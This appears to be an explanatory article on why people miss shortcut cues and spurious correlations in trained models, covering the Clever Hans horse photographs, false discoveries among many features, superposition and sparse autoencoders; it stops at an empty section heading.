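# Why people struggle to find spurious correlations in learned feature spaces

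## What a shortcut is and what an auditor has to establish

A classifier is a program that learns from correctly labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, such as "horse" to a photograph. Training pushes the model towards correct answers on those examples, regardless of which cues it uses. A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that holds in the available data but not in the situations the model is meant for. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. People who inspect datasets and models for shortcuts often miss them, even when the cue is clearly visible.

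A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used as a standard test of image recognition. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on it: a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that scores a picture by weighing summaries of its small patches. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking pictures with horses above pictures without) of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier. The team also computed heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that raised the score for "horse". These highlighted the horse and its rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they were brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag.

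About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. When the team erased it from one of them, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier answered "horse". By contrast, erasing the tag barely changed the network's answer. The tag had been in a public benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed it. A later experiment has raised doubts about how much the finding shows.

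The effect takes its name from Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission that watched him that September saw no signals and ruled out trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse under controlled conditions. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the taps reached the right number. Onlookers who did not know about the movement never saw Pfungst make it, however closely they watched. Pfungst confirmed this cue by moving on purpose. When Hans was told to tap 13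 but Pfungst stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations. The whole list is the input's representation at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the presence of a copyright tag. The network often encodes a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across several activations, rather than in a single activation.

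In a toy layer with only three activations, pasting a tag onto any photograph adds 3 to the first, 4 to the second and nothing to the third. The direction of that change, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The feature's value is then 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second.

| Photograph | Activations | Score along the tag direction |
|---|---|---|
| A, no tag | (4, −3, 5) | 0 |
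| A, tag pasted in | (7, 1, 5) | 5 |
| B, no tag | (8, −6, 1) | 0 |
| C, no tag | (−4, 3, 2) | 0 |

The score separates the tagged photograph from the others, but no single activation does. B has a higher first activation than the tagged photograph and C has a higher second activation, though neither has a tag. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and the reader isn't given values like the 0.6 and 0.8 used here.

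The toy layer also shows how a model can encode a cue without using it. Suppose the model computes its score for "horse" by adding the first and third activations. Pasting the tag onto photograph A then raises the score from 9 to 12. If the model uses only the third activation, the score is 5 with or without the tag. Both models have the same representation, but only the one that uses the first activation relies on the tag. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when somebody changes the cue and holds everything else as fixed as possible.

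### Two senses of "spurious"

The opposite of a spurious cue is a core feature, a property that relates to the label in the way the task intends. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used paid online workers to sort visual features. It counted a feature as core if it was part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog, and as spurious otherwise.

The term "spurious correlation" covers two different things. One is a coincidence in a finite sample. Suppose a trait is unrelated to horses and appears in half of all photographs. In a set of five horse pictures and five others, the chance that it appears in every horse picture and none of the others is 1 in 1,024. With ten of each, the chance falls to about one in a million. More data of the same kind fixes this problem. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls it sampling noise.

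The other is a real association that fails once the model is in use. The copyright tag is an example. More photographs from the same sources would only have made the association look firmer, whereas data from somewhere else exposes it. *Discover and Cure* (2023) defines a spurious attribute as one that goes with the label in some environments (sources or settings of data) but not in others. For example, beds go with cats in a dataset if the photographers mostly found their cats in bedrooms.

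Such an association can appear even in carefully collected data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations introduced by sampling, like a photographer's tag, from those already present in the world. Its running example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so a model that uses only the background will often be right, but it will misclassify a landbird photographed in front of a lake.

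Statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation that is not causal, which includes both senses and other cases too. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the moon, so brightness could predict the tides fairly well for as long as the moon exists. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal definition. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, 12 used it. Far more used "spurious" for a correlation that would not carry over to new data (126 papers) or was not relevant to the task (104). Others used it for a correlation that did harm or that a person would not use.

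### What a correlation in the data establishes

There is a formal condition for an attribute *a* and a label *y* to be associated, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, take as their starting point:

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

The left side is the share of examples with the attribute that have label *y*, and the right side is the share of all examples that have label *y*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show horses, and a tag appears on 20 of the horse photographs and no others. The probability of "horse" is 0.1 overall and 1 given the tag, so the condition holds.

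The inequality also holds for many other features. If 90 photographs show hooves and 80 of those are of horses, the probability of "horse" given hooves is about 0.89, and hooves are an excellent core feature. The inequality cannot distinguish the hooves from the tag, and there is a proof that data alone cannot determine which correlation is spurious. It also admits coincidences, since its two sides are rarely exactly equal in a finite sample. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore add a significance test and repeat it on held-out examples.

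The condition also does not show that a model uses the attribute. Ravuru and Srivastava worked with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To find out which such cues mattered, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, then measured how much a classifier's answer changed. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on the same pairs. Nine of ten cues changed BERT's answers in the expected direction, but only six changed RoBERTa's, and cues for contradiction that BERT used did not affect RoBERTa. In a sentiment task, none of the candidate cues affected the model. These results are better evidence than the horse photographs, because Lapuschkin and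 colleagues had tuned their neural network on a later edition of the collection, which may partly explain why the tag did not affect it.

### The auditor's four tasks

An auditor is a person or program that checks a model or dataset for faults without knowing beforehand what they are. To report a shortcut, the auditor has to notice a candidate cue, put it into words, judge it spurious and show that the model relies on it. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

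Neither the commission in Berlin nor the many users of PASCAL VOC noticed the cue at all. Describing a cue correctly is a separate difficulty. Wilhelm von Osten, who owned Hans, knew that something passed between questioner and horse, but thought that Hans heard questions spoken silently in the mind. His experiments seemed to support this, but Pfungst could not reproduce them. Another regular questioner tried to mislead the horse with gestures, happened to choose ones that had no effect, and could easily conclude that visual signals played no part. An auditor who has the wrong description of a cue runs the wrong test and gets a reassuring result.

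Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for. In the bird example, the background is spurious because the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Some features are clearly spurious, such as the metal token that a pneumonia model picked up on in chest X-rays, which technicians place on the patient in a slightly different position at each hospital. The hurdles in the horse photographs are harder to judge. Many of the photographs without a tag came from show-jumping events, and the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. An auditor could see this and accept it as sensible use of context, unless they knew that the model would also have to find horses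 in fields.

Tests of reliance can also go wrong. The first blinders that von Osten allowed were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had not seen the questioner, so the horse appeared to need no visual signal, and a Berlin newspaper reported that he could do sums in blinders. Editing a photograph or a sentence but leaving part of the cue behind can likewise make a model appear not to rely on that cue.

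### What manual review consists of

The simplest method is to look through samples of the data. At five seconds a picture, one pass through PASCAL VOC 2007 takes about fourteen hours, which is tedious but possible. However, a copyright tag on a single photograph is unremarkable. An auditor would suspect it only if they were paying attention to the corners and remembered that the tags keep appearing in pictures of horses and not in pictures of cars or sofas.

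Reviewers also collect the test inputs that the model got wrong and look for what they have in common. This works if the test data contain enough counterexamples, inputs that break the usual pairing of cue and label, such as a car with a copyright tag. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that test sets frequently share the training set's spurious correlation, in which case the shortcut produces right answers and leaves few errors to examine.

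A third source is explanations of single decisions. These are usually heatmaps, made by feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version that passes the output backwards through the model and divides it up at each step, so that the scores of all the pixels add up to the output. Other tools make the smallest change to an input that flips the answer. Either way, somebody has to look at the results one by one, which Lapuschkin and colleagues describe as laborious and costly. Inspecting them is also unreliable. Their neural network, which had looked sound on horses, partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of the picture to make it square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The team had gone through heatmaps for all twenty classes without spotting this, and found it only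 after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

Finally, a reviewer can look inside the model. Reviewers usually take one unit or direction, collect the inputs that activate it most, and name what those inputs share. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that reviewers generally check such a name by how well it predicts when the direction will be active, and that a name for something merely correlated with the feature can pass this check. In the horse data, a direction that encoded the copyright tag would be most active on pictures of horses, so a reviewer would naturally name it "horse".

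The remedy is to change the model's internal state and watch the output. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. That is good evidence of what the feature does, but working out which features to change took a lot of human effort for each prompt.

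## How many correlations a large feature space offers

Checking what a single direction does takes a lot of work, and one layer of a network can have many thousands of directions. Auditors often list them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one feature. An ordinary dictionary might have 16,384 latents. An auditor who compares all of them with the label "horse" will find some that correlate with it by chance, and the strongest chance correlation gets stronger as the dictionary grows.

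### The best match among unrelated features

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. A feature unrelated to the label will rarely have a correlation of exactly 0 in a finite sample. With n examples, the size of its correlation is typically around 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples and 0.1 for 100. The largest of many such correlations is much bigger. Similarly, one person rolling five dice will seldom get five sixes, but if 16,384 people each roll five dice, about two of them will.

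Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, worked out how large the best chance match gets. For p features that are independent of each other and of the label, it is approximately

√(2 ln p / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes values that follow a bell curve, and a sample large enough that ln p is small next to √n. Since ln 16,384 is about 9.7, it gives 0.14 with 1,000 examples and 0.44 with 100. The second figure is a little high, because √100 is barely larger than 9.7, and a more exact version in the same paper puts it nearer 0.40. Adding features has less effect than one might expect. Sixteen times as many, 262,144, would only raise the 0.14 to 0.16. Sample size matters more, since four times as many examples halve the figure.

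In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2014) generated 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables for 60 examples and recorded the strongest correlation between the first variable and any other. Over 1,000 repetitions, this correlation was stronger with 6,400 variables than with 800. They then searched for the four other variables whose weighted sum best matched the first. With 6,400 variables, the first was "practically indistinguishable" from a weighted sum of four unrelated variables.

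### Why combinations do better

There are about 70 trillion ways to choose four variables from 6,400, which gives far more opportunities for a chance correlation than the single variables do. A weighted sum of unrelated features can also correlate with the label more strongly than any one of them, because each feature happens to match a different part of the label's pattern. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, proved that for independent features the square of the best combined correlation is roughly the sum of the squares of the largest individual correlations. If ten such features each correlate with the label at 0.12, the squares add up to 0.144, so the combined correlation is about 0.38.

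This happens even when some of the features are relevant. One of their simulations had 160 examples and 400 features, four of which influenced the outcome. The team selected features with the lasso, a standard method that fits a weighted sum while keeping the number of features small. They compared each fit with the level that the best combination of unrelated features would exceed only 5% of the time.

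| Features selected | Relevant ones among them | Correlation of the fit | Chance level (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 19 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 35 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Cross-validation, the usual way to decide how many features to keep, selected 35, of which 31 were irrelevant. The fit looked better than with 15 features, but it was no longer better than chance.

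Real measurements gave a similar result. Fan, Shao and Zhou used the lasso on data from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. The lasso selected 25 of them, and the fit correlated with the true values at 0.92, which was no better than chance. Only a much smaller selection of three measurements beat chance. In *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions*, Fan and Zhou (2015) extended the method to yes/no labels like those of a classifier. Their example used 40 genes, chosen from 10,707, to predict which of 246 cancer patients would go three years without a further event. This fit was also no better than chance.

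Fan, Guo and Hao propose to remedy this by splitting the data in two, selecting features on one half and measuring them again on the other. A feature that matched by luck in the first half is very unlikely to match again in the second. An auditor can do the same with latents, as long as nobody has already used the second half to decide what to look for.

### Testing thousands of features at once

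A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the feature and the label were unrelated. Researchers often accept anything below 0.05. If all 16,384 latents are unrelated to the label, about 819 will still pass. If 100 latents are associated with the label and the test detects them all, the auditor's list will contain those 100 and about 814 false alarms, so 89% of its entries will be false.

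In a well-known 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. Over 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the random model's activations could also predict the sentiment to some extent, and the correction doesn't remove that result. Random weights still pass on some information about which words went in, so the association is real, although it isn't evidence of what training did.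 The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and comparing the results.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A latent would then need a p-value below about 0.000003, which many real associations would miss. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It works as follows:

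1. Choose an acceptable rate, such as 10%.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank k a threshold of 10% × k divided by the number of tests.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its own threshold, and report it together with every smaller one.

With ten latents, the top of the list might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
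| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 |

If the other four p-values are all above 0.3, the fifth is the last to meet its threshold. The auditor reports the first five, including the third, which missed its own threshold. The reasoning is that ten unrelated latents would produce an average of 0.5 p-values below 0.05 (10 × 0.05). Here there are five, so about a tenth of them are probably false positives. Bonferroni's correction at 10% would keep only the first.

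The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent and for some kinds of positive dependence, but a network's latents are often correlated in more complicated ways. Under arbitrary dependence, the guaranteed limit is higher by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m tests (Sun, 2026, *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*). For 16,384 tests this factor is about 10.3, so a 10% target guarantees nothing. The known failures are much milder. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved a long-standing conjecture that the target holds for a common type of test whatever the correlations, but in the counterexample a 1% target gives a false discovery rate only slightly above 1%.

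The bigger practical problem is variation between datasets. Sun simulated 10,000 tests with an expected false share of 9%. The standard deviation of the false share across datasets was about one percentage point when the tests were independent and about five points when they had a typical correlation of 0.1 with each other, though the average hardly changed. An auditor usually has one dataset, and its false share could be well above the target.

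### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder latents

Knockoffs are another way to limit the false discovery rate, and they account for correlations between features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied them to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 labelled sentences.

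Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. For each one, a program generated a knockoff, a synthetic column of numbers that correlates with the other latents much as the original does. The program never used the labels, so a knockoff cannot contain any information about them beyond what the real latents provide. Enkhbayar then fitted a classifier to all 1,024 columns and subtracted the size of each knockoff's weight from that of its original. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative differences therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 latents exceeded it.

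Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is too strong, because a latent can also miss the cutoff when the sample is too small or when another latent carries the same information. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences it was trained on. The knockoffs also assume that activations follow a bell curve, which poorly describes latents that are zero most of the time.

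The first step is the most worrying for an auditor looking for shortcuts. It removed more than 98% of the latents because their average activation was low, and it would probably also remove a latent that responds only to an occasional watermark. A watermark latent that survived could well pass the test, because it really would be associated with the label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method may lose rare features and that it finds associations rather than causes.

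### Correlations that more data do not remove

The largest chance correlation among 16,384 features falls from 0.14 to 0.014 when the sample grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas a systematic correlation stays the same. If photographers' habits give a cue a correlation of 0.05 with the label, it is hard to distinguish from chance correlations in the smaller sample but easy to distinguish in the larger one.

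Many shortcuts are still strong enough to stand out from chance correlations. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the copyright tag has a correlation of 0.43 with "horse", three times that of the best chance match, and hooves have a correlation of 0.83. A statistical test would flag both without distinguishing the shortcut from the real feature.

Fan, Han and Liu compare a chance correlation to finding two unrelated people who look alike, and a genuine but unintended one to bumping into an acquaintance. Both happen easily in a big city. To tell the two kinds of correlation apart, they shuffled the rows of gene data from 148 prostate cancer samples, which broke any real relationship. The original data contained more strong correlations than the shuffled data, and chance could not explain the difference.

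### The competency argument

Systematic correlations may be nearly universal in language data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, observe that context can reverse the effect of any word. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, such as the presence of a word. If understanding language is such a problem, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

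People who write or collect examples do not produce balanced data. Gardner and colleagues model this with a writer who draws reviews from a balanced source but rejects some of the negative ones that contain "amazing". If the writer rejects a fraction r of those, the share of positive reviews among the remaining reviews with "amazing" is 1/(2 − r). A writer who rejects one in five ends up with 56% instead of 50%. More reviews from the same writer make the estimate of 56% more precise, so even a slight bias eventually becomes statistically significant.

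They tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled like those in MNLI, by checking all 28,000 of its words. Even after Bonferroni correction, a very large number were significantly associated with a label. Frequent words need only a small imbalance to be significant. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label about 57% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from three balanced labels, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The words most strongly associated with the "neutral" label included "for" and "to", which someone reading through examples would be unlikely to suspect.

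These small imbalances also affected models. The team took a language model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model's average probability for the label differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". Single words are very unnatural inputs, as the team admits, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

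Three replies appeared in 2022. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) agrees that almost every word will correlate with the label but denies that all these correlations are equally spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only someone who knows what the task is about can make that distinction, so Eisenstein argues that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious, but that correlation alone is not enough.

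Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features from those that are necessary but insufficient. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The word "not" is necessary, because without it a reader often cannot tell whether two sentences contradict each other, but a model should not answer "contradiction" whenever it appears. This complicates testing for reliance by removing a feature, because a model that changes its answer when a director's name is removed has a fault, while one that changes its answer when "not" is removed may be working correctly. The auditor has to keep "not" and change the rest of the sentence, and the result can then depend on which sentences are used. For example, a RoBERTa model that had to reject pairs with many shared words was right 56.2% of the time on one specially built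 test and 93.6% of the time on similar pairs from MNLI.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept the argument about single words and extend it to combinations. Their toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorize the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing every combination as well would leave the model nothing to learn from. They also argue that models should keep some of these correlations to use when the context doesn't settle the matter. One example is the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

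The definition in *Competency Problems* suits its purpose, which was to test whether a machine understands language. *Competency Problems* concedes that the word "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants an accurate classifier. The definition is less useful to an auditor, because it treats every correlation as spurious and so gives no indication of which to examine first. But none of the replies disputes that such correlations are everywhere. An auditor who asks for all the significant ones in a large text dataset will get a very long list.

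### The cost of reading

At one minute each, reading 16,384 latents takes 273 hours, or about seven working weeks. A dictionary of 262,144 takes about 4,370 hours, more than two years of full-time work. A minute is enough to glance at the inputs that activate a latent most, but not to test what the latent does. A statistical shortlist helps a great deal. Reading the 129 latents from the knockoff experiment would take just over two hours, but they were selected from the 512 most active latents, not from the whole dictionary.

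Reading latents one at a time also misses cues made of two features together, like the word pairs in the toy dataset. The 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, and checking them at a minute each would take one person over a thousand working years. A program could test them all, but at the 5% level it would raise around 6.7 million false alarms. If the pairs behaved like independent features, the strongest chance correlation in 1,000 examples would also rise from 0.14 to about 0.19, so a real two-feature cue would have to be stronger than a single-feature cue to stand out.

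## How networks store features and why single units mislead

A neuron, the unit that computes one activation, can respond to several unrelated features because a feature is often a direction across several neurons. Reading individual neurons can therefore mislead an auditor, although it takes less time than reading a large dictionary. A layer usually has only a few thousand neurons, and at a minute each, 4,096 would take about 68 hours.

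### Two features spread over two neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and two features, "horse" and "copyright tag", each with the value 5 when present and 0 when absent. In the tidiest arrangement, the first neuron encodes the horse and the second encodes the tag. Turning both directions clockwise by about 37° gives (0.8, −0.6) for the horse and (0.6, 0.8) for the tag. The activations change as follows:

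| Photograph | One feature per neuron | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, no tag | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
| Tag, no horse | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Horse and tag | (5, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the layer holds the same information as before. For the tagged horse, 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 still gives 5 for the tag. An auditor who doesn't know those weights has to read the neurons one by one. The first is highest for horses, so the auditor would name it "horse". The second is highest for a tag without a horse, but the data has no such photographs if every tag is on a picture of a horse. Its highest activation is then 1, for the tagged horses, which is barely above the 0 for a photograph with neither feature.

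Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several features. Which features a neuron responds to depends on how the feature directions happen to lie relative to the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates this by rotating two feature directions 45° relative to the neurons. The two directions stay at 90° to each other, so somebody who knows them can still read both features exactly.

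### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 activations has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer stores more features than that by using directions that overlap. Reading along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference.

The smallest example in the survey stores two features in a single activation. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both look absent. If each feature appears independently in half of all inputs, that happens a quarter of the time. If each appears in 1% of inputs, it happens once in 10,000, so features that are rarely active can share an activation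 with few errors.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to pass several features through a narrow layer. When features were often active, a two-dimensional layer kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became active less often, the layer held four as two opposite pairs, and then five as a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows how a network suppresses interference. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so their overlap is 0.31. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, reading along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Networks commonly apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes the last two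 readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU also removes the two false readings of 0.31, but it reduces the true reading to 0.69. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the toy networks could not reconstruct their overlapping features well without suppressing small interference in this way.

Storing more features than there are dimensions works only while few features are active. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features stored as directions 120° apart in a plane. A single active feature can be read perfectly, but if all three are equally active, they add up to zero. The activations are then identical to those of an input with none of the features, so no method of reading them can tell the two inputs apart.

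### How much room there is

Large layers have far more room than these examples suggest. In d dimensions, at least about

exp(d ε² / 4)

directions can have pairwise cosines between −ε and ε. The argument, which Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, use for a result about the memory needs of language models, goes like this:

1. Choose M directions at random by setting each of the d coordinates to either 1/√d or −1/√d.
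2. For any one pair, the chance that the cosine falls outside the limits is at most 2 exp(−d ε² / 2). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random terms can stray from its average.
3. There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all breaks the limits is below M² exp(−d ε² / 2).
4. If M is no larger than exp(d ε² / 4), this chance is less than 1. At least one choice of M directions must therefore satisfy the limits for every pair.

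For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number that fit at right angles. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 4,096 as the width of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, and notes that a cosine within 0.1 of zero means an angle between 84° and 96°. Doubling the width squares the number of directions, to about 784 million. The formula gives only a lower limit, and a poor one for narrow layers. With 768 dimensions it gives 7, although 768 directions fit at right angles.

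Real representations are less evenly spread. Luisto measured the cosines between the vectors that language models assign to words and word fragments before any processing. The cosines averaged 0.44 in one version of BERT and 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, but only 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa. Each of these vectors probably combines many features, so the averages don't directly measure the overlap between features.

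Small overlaps add up when many features are active. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 100 other features are active, each with value 1, their combined interference along the tag direction is typically around 10/64, or 0.16. An auditor who knew the exact direction would still struggle to distinguish a faint tag with value 0.2 from this interference.

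### Patterns in random directions

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tests the practice of naming a unit after the inputs that activate it most. The team, at Google, took sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They collected the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer, and did the same for randomly chosen directions. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences.

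| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | They disagreed | Neither found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 29 sets of random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns also changed with the collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one Wikipedia set began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, the neurons had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

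Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and look alike. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences differ from one collection to another. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. This can't explain most of the effect, because both annotators found patterns much less often in random sentences. The samples were small, but the similarity between neurons and random directions is hard to dismiss. An auditor who sees a clear pattern among the top examples can conclude that the network groups those inputs together, but that would be true of almost any direction.

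The team recommends checking every interpretation on several datasets, which would have exposed the error in the first reading of neuron 221. This helps less when an auditor has only the dataset that contains the shortcut.

### When the strongest examples hide a known bias

A name based on a unit's top examples can also be correct and still leave out the shortcut. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small image network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. They biased the training pictures by placing squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right about 60% of the time. They then ranked pictures by the network's score for "square".

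The six highest-scoring pictures were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The team also picked six pictures at random from around the point where the score changes sign. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. A likely explanation is that a large, clear square gets a high score wherever it is, while position matters more when the network classifies the shape with low confidence.

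Six pictures are very few, and the researchers knew what bias to look for. At this level, the bias had not lowered the network's accuracy on unbiased test pictures, although the team reports the same pattern at levels where it did. The experiment is still a warning about the usual routine, because an auditor who looked only at the top six pictures would have correctly called the unit "square" and had no reason to suspect position.

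### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition by finding a separate direction for each feature. An SAE processes the activations x of one input as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights and adds a learned offset, which produces one number for each latent.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so that some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.
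3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its latent's direction, which has length 1, and adds the results together with another offset. The sum is the reconstruction, x̂.
4. During training, a loss measures how bad the result is. It is the squared distance between x and x̂, and some designs add a penalty for active latents. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the loss.

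Written as formulas, with z for the latents' values and σ for the sparsity rule:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

L0 is the average number of active latents per input. For the tagged horse with activations (7, 1), an ideal dictionary would contain the horse direction and the tag direction. The encoder would output 5 for each, and the decoder would reconstruct the activations exactly, as 5 × (0.8, −0.6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1). However, the SAE isn't given the features during training. Its loss is low for any set of directions that reconstructs the activations from few latents, and the features the network uses may not be the best set for that.

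### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

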